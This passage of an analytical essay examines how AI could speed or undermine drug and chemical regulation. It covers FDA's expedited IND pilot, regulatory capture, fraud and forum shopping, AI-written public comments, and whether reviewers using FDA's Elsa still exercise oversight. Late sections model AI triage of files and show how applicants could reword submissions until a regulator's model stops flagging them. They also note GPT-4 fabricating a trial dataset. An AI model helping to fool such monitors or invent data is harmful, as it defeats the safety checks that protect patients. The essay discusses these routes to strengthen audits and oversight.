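A company in the pilot works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials for drug companies. The institution checks the animal data, the manufacturing details and the trial plan, and sends its recommendations to FDA. FDA comments on each part as it becomes ready. When the last part arrives, the usual 30-day review begins, and FDA can still impose a hold. Meanwhile the ethics board can start work on a draft plan, and hospitals can negotiate their contracts.

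The lawyer Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that most of the time saved would therefore come before and after FDA's review. Finding a fault early could also spare a company months of repeated work. The pilot is less certain to save reviewers time, because they will have to answer several rounds of questions instead of one. Wicks also reports that FDA intends to "stay true" to its early advice. This would reassure companies, but it could make reviewers reluctant to change their minds if the complete file shows a new risk.

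The pilot's critics doubt that the 30-day review needed fixing. FDA put only 125 of 1,410 investigational new drug applications (8.9 percent) on hold in fiscal 2013, according to *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) by the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies medical products. Clinical development takes a median of about 8.3 years, the centre adds, and 30 days is about 1 percent of that.

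It treats conflicts of interest as a bigger concern. After the pilot, FDA expects companies to pay the institutions directly, and an institution that wants repeat business has a reason not to raise awkward questions. The same institution might also run the trial and operate the ethics board that approves it. The arrangement resembles the FAA's use of Boeing employees, except that the institutions only advise and FDA still makes every decision. That difference could shrink in practice if AI multiplied the number of INDs and FDA's reviewers had time to read only the institutions' summaries.

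Some reformers want to go further and let companies start certain early trials by notifying the regulator, as Australia does. There, an ethics committee assesses the trial, and the national regulator doesn't evaluate the data beforehand. Supporters point out that Australia has used this scheme since the 1990s and attracts many first trials from foreign companies, although generous tax refunds also help. They argue that small trials with close medical supervision don't need two reviews.

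FDA's record of holds gives a rough idea of what the US would lose under a notification rule. If the rate from 2013 still applied, FDA would have placed holds on about 174 of the 1,960 new INDs it received in 2025. Most holds in 2013 concerned manufacturing, and companies could often correct the fault. Under notification, such trials could begin with the fault uncorrected unless the ethics board noticed it, and few ethics boards employ specialists in drug manufacturing. Notification would also end any overload of FDA reviewers at this stage, because it would end their review.

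### Which kinds of speed are risky

Accepting less evidence is the best-documented risk. That risk may be worth taking for a deadly disease with no good treatment, as long as the FDA can make companies finish the confirmatory trials and will remove drugs that fail them. None of these studies found harm from hiring more reviewers, and the gains under the user-fee law suggest that hiring more helps.

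Cutting idle time should be fairly safe too, since reviewers see the same evidence and have just as much time to read it. But some waiting is useful. An ethics board that approves a draft plan has to review it again if the FDA later changes the dose, and a company that files the day its trial ends has had little time to find its own mistakes.

After almost two decades of argument, researchers still disagree about the effect of tight deadlines. FDA could study the question better than outside researchers can, because it knows how many hours reviewers spent on each drug and what doubts they recorded. It could give a randomly chosen half of standard applications two more months. Difficult drugs would then be spread evenly between the groups, so a difference in later warnings would suggest that the deadline was the cause. This would take at least five years of approvals, plus several more for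 side effects to appear.

The IND pilot could produce answers sooner. If more companies apply than FDA can accept, the agency could choose among them by lottery and compare how often holds or serious injuries occur in the trials of those accepted and those turned away. It could also have its own reviewers assess some files before seeing the institution's advice, and count the faults the institution missed.

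## How applicants could capture or bypass the regulator

Even if Congress doesn't relax an approval rule, companies that dislike it can try to influence the officials who apply it, deceive them, or move their work to a country with looser requirements. Companies have done all of this without AI, and their record gives some idea of what AI could make easier.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

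The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new competitors, action against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers over cash, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. For example, the agency that then regulated American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

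Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The pattern suggests that economic interests influenced the rules, but good roads are also a sensible reason to allow heavier trucks.

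Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea. Later economists have softened his claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman thinks a rule can do good overall and still favour large firms, and gives the FDA's drug requirements as an example.

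In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) want much better evidence before anyone calls an agency captured. Showing that a company had a motive or gained from a decision is not enough. The critic must say what would serve the public, in terms that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

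In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney predicted that the agency would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, although scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture happened.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets rules weakened instead of using them to keep rivals out. Corrosive capture threatens oversight of AI-driven research more than the use of rules against rivals does. If big drug companies make approval needlessly expensive, they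 harm competitors and patients, but a regulator still examines the products. If they get the evidence requirements cut, the regulator may have little evidence to examine.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the test will miss some captured agencies, because companies rarely leave proof of their intentions.

### Fees, jobs and advisers

Drug companies paid for 75 percent of FDA's budget for reviewing branded and generic drugs in 2017, up from 27 percent in 1993, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. A company pays the same application fee whether or not FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. The industry gets its influence by negotiating review targets with FDA each time the fees come up for renewal.

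The industry clearly acted and policy clearly changed, which meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The test also requires evidence of harm, which is missing because Philipson's study estimated a large net gain and researchers still dispute the effect of the deadlines.

There is more direct evidence on the revolving door, the movement of staff between the agency and the industry. Of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Lincoln's *Study counts U.S. healthcare regulators in ‘revolving door’ with private industry* reports that nearly a third of political appointees at the US health department left for industry and about 15 percent had come from it. These figures show that reviewers have a reason to please companies, but they don't show whether reviewers do so. In KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They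 Often Work For Pharma*, former FDA deputy commissioner Joshua Sharfstein argues that too many people check each decision for one reviewer to distort it.

Yang (2023), in *The FDA Revolving Door*, tested whether reviewers who later joined the industry had behaved differently while at the FDA. The study linked the careers of 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers went to drug companies that had applications before the agency in those years. These reviewers were no more likely than their colleagues to approve a drug on the first attempt. But drugs approved by the senior reviewers among them had more reports of side effects, which Yang interprets as a sign of leniency. The junior ones spent longer on their reviews, perhaps to show future employers how capable they were.

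Hiring former reviewers also seemed to help companies make better applications. Companies whose staff had more FDA experience won more first-time approvals, and their drugs had fewer reported side effects. Yang says the study can't show whether the revolving door does more harm than good. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of quality, because they depend on how many people take a drug and how ill those people are. Review length is an imperfect measure of a reviewer's diligence, because a review may take longer when the application is difficult.

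The law only partly restricts moves between the FDA and industry. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* explains that a criminal statute bars FDA staff from working on matters that affect their own finances. But after they leave, they may help a company "behind the scenes" in its dealings with the agency. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024) reports that the FDA has advised departing staff that this is allowed. The FDA denied that such work necessarily amounts to lobbying.

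Companies can also pay the outside experts who advise FDA. Of 107 doctors who had advised it on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies. FDA's advisory committees also include patient and consumer representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022 at which the committees voted. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review.

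Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties changed any votes, and a patient group may want a drug approved for its own reasons. But at least 60 percent of committee votes are not unanimous, so one or two members could sometimes decide the outcome. The FDA often, but not always, follows its committees' recommendations.

FDA's approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, comes closer to meeting the full test for capture. In November 2020, none of FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that FDA officials had told the advisers the agency would not rely on amyloid, and that the officials seem to have worked out the approval plan with Biogen.

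Policy moved in Biogen's favour, and the company took part in the process. It's harder to show that Biogen caused the decision, since FDA officials may have wanted to give desperate patients something to try. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* concludes that the case is consistent with regulatory capture but that capture doesn't fully explain it.

### Political pressure at FDA in 2026

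An industry that can't persuade the reviewers can complain to the politicians who appoint the reviewers' superiors. In the United States, a company can't sell a new e-cigarette unless FDA finds that allowing its sale is appropriate for protecting public health. *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* (Perrone and Kim, 2026) reports that vaping executives told President Trump in the spring of 2026 that Makary, FDA's commissioner, was blocking their products. In early May the agency abruptly authorised the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes and loosened its guidelines on marketing, and Makary resigned on 12 May.

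In November Makary told Politico that aides at the White House and the health department had pressed for "getting more vapes approved and catering to lobbyists", according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence of intent and action by an industry, together with a sudden change of policy. But Makary had lost his job and has a reputation to defend. A critic would also have to show that vapes do more harm than good, because some adults may use them to quit smoking.

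Other pressure on FDA came from outside the regulated industries or pushed in several directions. Anti-abortion groups accused Makary of delaying a review of the abortion pill mifepristone. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics division and had earlier studied the revolving door, twice lost the post after clashes with specialty drug companies and patient groups. FDA at first refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, then agreed when the company threatened a formal challenge and appealed to the White House. The public may have gained from that decision as well as Moderna, since FDA agreed only to review the vaccine.

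Leaders also came and went too quickly to defend a consistent policy. By Perrone and Kim's count, six people ran FDA's drug centre within a year. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) counts four, perhaps because it leaves out some temporary directors. One director, the cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, disagreed with Makary over drug reviews and announced his retirement after three weeks. In September the administration filled four senior posts, including the heads of drugs, vaccines and tobacco, according to Associated Press' *FDA fills four senior roles* (2026).

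The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November as support among Republican senators wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). On 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, replacing Kyle Diamantas, who had led the agency since May. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

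Drug companies complained about the turnover, inconsistent standards and the habit of overruling career scientists, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary to resign, capping turbulent tenure*. So the events as a whole don't look like capture by the drug industry. The turmoil still weakens the agency's power to refuse approval, because an official who has watched several superiors leave knows they might lose their own job over an unpopular refusal. Groups with access to the president have also learned that complaints can work.

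### Cheating on the test

Volkswagen deceived regulators for about six years. American law requires a carmaker to get a certificate from the EPA that a model meets emissions limits. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and turned the emissions controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold nearly half a million of them in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

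Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators had approved earlier models without detecting the fraud, but they forced the company to admit it by threatening to withhold the next approval.

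Device makers have submitted false laboratory results too, sometimes without knowing it. Many pay outside laboratories to test whether a material irritates skin or poisons cells. In February 2024 FDA warned the industry that it was seeing more submissions with unreliable data from such laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some laboratories had copied results from other studies. In 2025 FDA said it would reject all study data from two Chinese laboratories until they corrected their problems. FDA hasn't published how many devices it cleared using false data, so nobody outside the agency can tell how often this happens.

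Reviewers noticed some of this because the same numbers turned up in different files. AI could remove that clue by inventing fresh numbers each time. In 2023 three eye specialists in Italy showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could produce a plausible dataset for a trial that never took place. Experts who examined it for the journal *Nature* found signs of invention, such as first names that didn't match patients' recorded sex. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. However, no approval is known to have relied on a trial that AI invented.

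### Moving the trial

Carpenter and Moss describe how banks chose their markets or legal form so that the least rigorous regulator would supervise them. Drug developers also have a choice, because they can decide where to run their trials. In fiscal 2008, 80 percent of the marketing applications that FDA approved for drugs and biologics contained data from foreign trials, according to a 2010 report by the health department's inspector general. Most companies go abroad for cheaper trials and more patients, not to escape scrutiny, and they must still satisfy FDA to sell in the United States. But the agency inspected only 0.7 percent of foreign trial sites that year, compared with 1.9 percent of American ones.

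There are also clear cases of evasion. In 2016 an American researcher, William Halford, tested a herpes vaccine on about 20 people, mostly Americans, on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. No ethics board had approved the trial, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Some participants later reported side effects. Halford hoped to use the results to win approval, but an FDA review after the trial could not protect the people who had already taken the vaccine.

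Australia and China attract early trials, and taking a trial there is legal. Since 1991, Australia has had a notification scheme that leaves the assessment of a trial to an ethics committee. The national regulator usually acknowledges a notice within about a week. It can stop a trial later, and trials of some higher-risk products, including certain gene-modified cells, need its approval before they start.

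China used to require express approval for clinical trials, which could take more than a year. In July 2018 it switched to tacit approval, which lets a trial go ahead if the regulator does not object within 60 working days. In September 2025, after a pilot in Beijing and Shanghai, it cut the period to 30 working days for qualifying innovative drugs.

China's 30 working days are about six weeks, which is longer than FDA's 30 calendar days. China's lead in early trials must therefore come more from lower costs, faster recruitment and hospital-led studies that don't need the national regulator's permission. Shortening FDA's review would not remove any of these advantages.

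American officials are nevertheless responding to competition from abroad for trials. In July 2026 the health department announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up early research by simplifying rules and using more data and technology. The movement of trials abroad can thus weaken the rules at home even if no company breaks them. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, quotes the chief medical officer of an AI trial company, who warns that faster regulation won't rescue a badly designed trial.

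### What automation changes

American agencies must invite public comments before changing most of their rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each, though investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality had used simple software to submit another 7.7 million.

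Most of those comments were easy to recognise as copies or variations on a template, but language models have been able to write less recognisable ones for years. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for poor people, more than half of all the comments the government received. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government which ones to disregard.

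Lobbyists have since used AI to lobby a real regulator. In 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the limits. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised many of the comments through an AI-assisted platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written anything. The comments may not have decided the vote, because opponents also lobbied the board in other ways.

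A federal agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments on a proposed rule, not count the comments. This gives it some protection against a million copies of one letter, but less against a thousand different technical objections, because it has to answer every significant one or risk losing in court. A company could use AI to write such objections to any rule that tightened approval, and tie up the scientists who would otherwise review products. Nobody has documented this yet, but it would require no new technology.

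Companies could also use AI to tailor applications to what reviewers tend to accept. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and since 2025 it has also published many of its refusal letters. An AI system could study these documents and tell a company which evidence has satisfied a particular office. Much of this would be welcome, since better applications take less time to review.

Companies could use the same knowledge to hide weaknesses. Suppose a drug is useless and each analysis of its trial has a 2.5 percent chance of making it look effective. If an AI system ran 20 independent analyses and the company submitted the best one, the chance of a favourable result would be about 40 percent. The FDA limits this by expecting companies to specify the main analysis before they see the results. Its reviewers would have to hold companies to that just as strictly when the evidence comes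 from computer models or hospital records, where a company may have looked at the data before writing the plan.

People have long searched for exemptions too. Makers of "legal highs" have repeatedly altered banned drugs just enough to escape the legal definition, and European monitors have recorded more than 1,000 such substances. Britain responded in 2016 by banning substances based on their effects instead of their structure. AI systems that design molecules could make such alterations much faster, and could do the same for industrial chemicals if a law made approval easier for some structures or quantities.

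Companies may be able to find lighter rules without leaving the United States. A 2025 Montana law lets licensed clinics offer patients drugs that have passed only the first phase of human trials. AI could help a small company find places with lighter rules and prepare applications for many countries at once. If an unsafe drug has a 5 percent chance of getting past each of ten regulators, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40 percent. The expense of applying everywhere now keeps many small companies from trying. How far AI will lower that expense is uncertain, because a new country may also require local trials, staff or factories.

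### Defences and the human applicant

Random retesting doesn't depend on who or what designed a product. The exhaust measurements that exposed Volkswagen's cheating would have worked equally well if an AI system had written the cars' software. A regulator can buy a device or chemical on the open market and have an independent laboratory test it under conditions the maker can't predict. This works for properties that can be measured quickly, such as a pill's purity or an engine's emissions. It can't replace a long trial, because retesting a drug's effect on survival would mean running the trial again.

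Inspections work partly for the same reason. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has the animals or patients listed in its records, regardless of who compiled the records. But inspections are too rare to deter much by themselves. If a company could gain $1 million by faking data at a foreign site, and only an inspection could expose it, the penalty would have to exceed $140 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average, at the 2008 inspection rate. Inspectors also learn a lot by questioning staff. In a laboratory run mostly by AI systems, they would have fewer people to question and would depend more on records kept by those same systems.

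Access to the full data protects against selective reporting. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared what FDA knew about 74 antidepressant trials with what doctors could read in journals. FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36, only three were published as clearly negative, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 22 were never published. FDA could see the difference because companies had to give it their plans and results. A 2007 law also required the agency to publish the analysis behind its approvals and companies to share some of their data with the public, as AI Now Institute explains. Access also protects against selective reporting by an AI applicant, provided that someone has time to analyse what could be much more data.

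Regulators can also save time and share warnings by relying on one another's work. Since January 2024 Britain has let companies base an application on an approval from one of several trusted regulators, including FDA, and it aims to decide the simplest cases within 60 days. RAPS reported that in November 2026 FDA announced a programme to help companies market their products in other countries. Such agreements close some gaps between countries, because other regulators can act on a refusal or a fraud found in one country. But they also spread mistakes, and if ten countries accepted one another's approvals, a company could enter all ten markets by deceiving only the weakest regulator. Each country should therefore keep the right to see the original data and to refuse approval.

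Legal liability depends most on people. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for 40 months and one for seven years. Under a 1975 Supreme Court decision, a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation of the food and drug law can be guilty even without having known about it. A company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system did the work. Someone with authority over that system could still be prosecuted, and so would have a reason to check it.

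An AI system has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. A fine punishes its owners only if their company has money, and a small company with one product may have very little. A manager who has no way to detect an AI system's mistakes can't prevent them, however severe the penalty.

Employees deter fraud because any of them might report it. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to federal regulators in 2015, and their inspection found serious faults. Today, a company that wants to falsify a large study needs many people to keep quiet. If AI systems did most of the work, it might need only two or three. Regulators could require AI systems to report suspected fraud directly to them, but the company would usually control the systems' instructions. It would be safer to reject important data unless a qualified person who saw the experiment can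 answer an inspector's questions about it.

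## Whether review assisted by AI is still human oversight

An agency with more files than its reviewers can read will probably give them AI before it hires enough new reviewers. FDA has already given its reviewers AI, and EPA plans to. Whether people still control the decision depends on how much of the evidence reviewers read themselves and whether they would notice the AI's mistakes.

### What FDA's reviewers use

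In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. Staff use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review trial plans, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, can also draft documents, analyse data and run custom agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. FDA has merged more than 40 data systems into one platform, HALO, and is connecting it to Elsa so reviewers no longer have to upload each document.

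In December 2025 FDA gave all staff optional AI agent tools for tasks that include premarket review and "review validation", a term it did not explain. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *How FDA itself is using AI* that reviewers are also testing systems that scan thousands of pages for contradictions or data that need an expert's attention. Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said that in one pilot the AI did in six minutes what takes a reviewer two to three days. Hogan Lovells tells companies to expect reviewers to query some documents with AI instead of reading them in full.

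Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. testified in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA's reviewers use AI to speed up drug approvals, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. Since 16 November, FDA has called AI "super intelligence" in new public documents because an executive order tells agencies to. FDA (2026) explains that the order keeps the legal definition of AI, so the new name doesn't mean that the tools have improved.

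People still sign FDA's decisions. Under the agency's rules, the director of a review division, or someone acting for the director, orders a clinical hold. A division or office director signs a drug's approval. The signature shows who is responsible for the decision, but not whether that person read the evidence or a summary of it. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told BioPharma Dive that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa for final decisions, but that FDA says too little about how they do use it.

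Most of the officials who introduced these tools have left, including Makary and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. In September FDA named Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026).

### EPA's planned chemistry assistant

EPA's plans are less advanced. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes an "AI Chemist Assistant" that would search databases for information on a new chemical and similar ones. EPA thought it might save hundreds of staff hours per review. A second tool, EcoVault, would summarise scientific studies. EPA's policy forbids staff from relying on AI answers they haven't thoroughly checked.

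It isn't clear whether reviewers had either tool by the end of 2026. EPA's public inventory for 2025 lists 82 AI uses, many of them for routine tasks such as scheduling, and classifies only one deployed use as high-impact. National Law Review calls the agency's adoption of AI "more aspirational than real".

Federal policy defines a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, public health. Agencies must assess a tool before deploying it for such a use, but EPA has refused to release its assessments. Two campaign groups appealed the refusal in September, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

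Errors in the AI search could do more damage than the tool's modest job suggests. EPA often has few test results for a new chemical, so its reviewers estimate the hazard from similar substances. If the search missed a similar substance that is toxic, the estimate could be badly wrong, and nothing in the file would show the error.

### How accurate the tools are

In June 2025 FDA officials said that Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent information, when staff used it to search document libraries, RAPS reported. A month later CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," said one employee quoted in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Six people are a small sample, and they were describing Elsa's first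 version.

FDA doesn't appear to have published an error rate for product reviews by any version. At a conference in May 2026, officials reported 98 percent accuracy for a different task, blacking out confidential passages in documents released to the public. According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), FDA has an automated test that compares AI output with the agency's own data, so it may know more than it has made public.

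At the same conference, Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, described a problem that better searching won't fix. An AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing whether the three were better studies. Its answers can also change from one query to the next.

FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, its analysis and how the results are used. This is hard to reconcile with the promised savings, because the more thoroughly a reviewer checks a six-minute summary, the less time it saves. The safest savings come from clerical work. FDA officials say reviewers used to spend about half their time gathering information. If AI did all of that, each reviewer could handle twice as many files, but a single doubling wouldn't keep up with compound growth for long.

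### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much. People may follow its wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it. Reviewers can guard against the first mistake by looking up the studies an AI cites, but they have to repeat the search to find a study it left out.

Experts also make mistakes when they are given wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

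Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent, and the others scored 85 percent.

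Explanations may not help much either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy to 62 percent. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was 64 percent, not a statistically significant improvement.

These experiments included far more errors than a good tool would make, and the participants had only minutes for each case. A team at FDA has months to review a marketing application and reanalyses the trial data itself. The results are more worrying for INDs, which FDA has 30 days to review, and for literature searches at EPA.

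Governments usually respond to such risks by requiring a person to supervise the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on whether people can do what they require. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people generally can't do what these policies ask, because they are poor at telling when to follow an algorithm's advice and when to overrule it.

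Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because a nominal supervisor makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and defend it in public, before using the tool. EPA does nearly the opposite by keeping its assessments secret. Much of the research that Green reviewed concerned predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, so it may understate what scientists can do in their own field. Green's argument still puts the burden of proof on agencies that offer "a human in the loop" as a safeguard.

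### Reading only the files that AI flags

If the volume of files keeps growing, an agency may go from using AI summaries to letting AI choose which files people read. FDA's triage pilots haven't gone that far. They pick out passages within a file for experts to read.

Suppose an agency receives N files a year and a share p of them contain a serious error. The AI flags a share s of the faulty files. Reviewers read only flagged files and find the error in a share h of the faulty ones. The expected number of missed errors is

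Np(1 − sh).

Let p be 5 percent and h be 80 percent, and suppose that the AI also wrongly flags 10 percent of sound files.

| Share of faulty files the AI flags | Errors missed among 1,000 files | Errors missed among 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 104 |
| 90% | 14 | 140 |
| 70% | 22 | 220 |
| 50% | 30 | 300 |

When an AI flags 90 percent of the faulty files among 10,000, reviewers read 1,400 files and catch 360 of the 500 errors. They would have caught 56 if they had picked the same number of files at random. The AI therefore greatly helps an agency that can't read everything. But the number of missed errors still grows in proportion to the number of files. To miss only 14 errors among 10,000 files, reviewers would have to find 97 percent of the errors they were shown, even if the AI flagged every faulty file.

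Of the 140 missed errors, 90 are in files that a reviewer read. The other 50 are among 8,600 files that nobody opened, and the agency doesn't know they exist. If people also read 500 of those files, chosen at random, they would find about two errors. Such an audit would hardly reduce the harm directly, but it would show how well the AI flags faulty files. If the AI flagged only half of them, the same audit would find about 11 errors, and the agency would know that something was wrong. The audit would add about a third to the reviewers' reading.

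### Can AI check AI?

A second AI could catch some of what the first one misses. If two models each flag 90 percent of faulty files and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag 99 percent. Supporters add that AI can read every page of every file, which no agency's staff could do if companies used AI to write much longer applications. Checking an analysis may also be easier than producing it.

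People might then judge arguments between AI models instead of reading the file themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. When two AI models argued for opposite answers, the human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. This is encouraging, because the judges knew much less than the models. But the models could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A research file may not contain the answer to a question such as whether a new drug damages the liver after five years.

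Different models' mistakes are also related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

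This matters most if applicants and regulators use the same model. Turow advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing, and some are building tools to do so. The table continues the example in which 500 of 10,000 files contain an error before any checking and an AI detects 90 percent of those errors.

| What applicants do before filing | Faulty files that reach the agency | Errors the agency catches | Errors that get through |
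|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 360 | 140 |
| Fix every error that the agency's model can find | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, but the agency uses an unrelated model that is just as good | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Reword files until the agency's model stops flagging them, and fix nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Honest applicants who use the regulator's model make the public safer, because 50 errors get through instead of 140. But the agency's own review then adds nothing, because its model can't detect any of the remaining errors. Dishonest applicants can use the same model to get every error through. A random audit of 500 files would quickly expose these applicants by finding about 20 errors instead of the usual two.

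An agency can't easily find an unrelated model, because only a few companies make the best ones. Athni reports that FDA has already had to move Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. After such a change, earlier tests of a tool's accuracy no longer apply, and reviewers have to learn a new pattern of mistakes. An agency that has let its staff shrink because the AI does so much also can't switch the AI off.

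Even if AI checkers were very accurate, the official who signs might not be able to say why a drug is safe. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption that accountability survives as long as somebody reviews the output. Officials already sign decisions based on analyses they haven't repeated, such as a toxicologist's. They can call in the toxicologist, who examined the data and can defend the conclusion, but there may be nobody to call in when AI did the work.

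Reviewers might also lose the skill to step in. Athni fears that they will spend less time with the original evidence and get worse at judging it. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

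### Keeping reviewers effective

Agencies could ask reviewers to record a judgment before they see the AI's. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who had to record a judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The method does more to keep reviewers independent than to make them accurate. It also loses most of the time that AI saves, so it makes more sense for the few questions that decide a case, such as whether a side effect is serious, than for the whole file.

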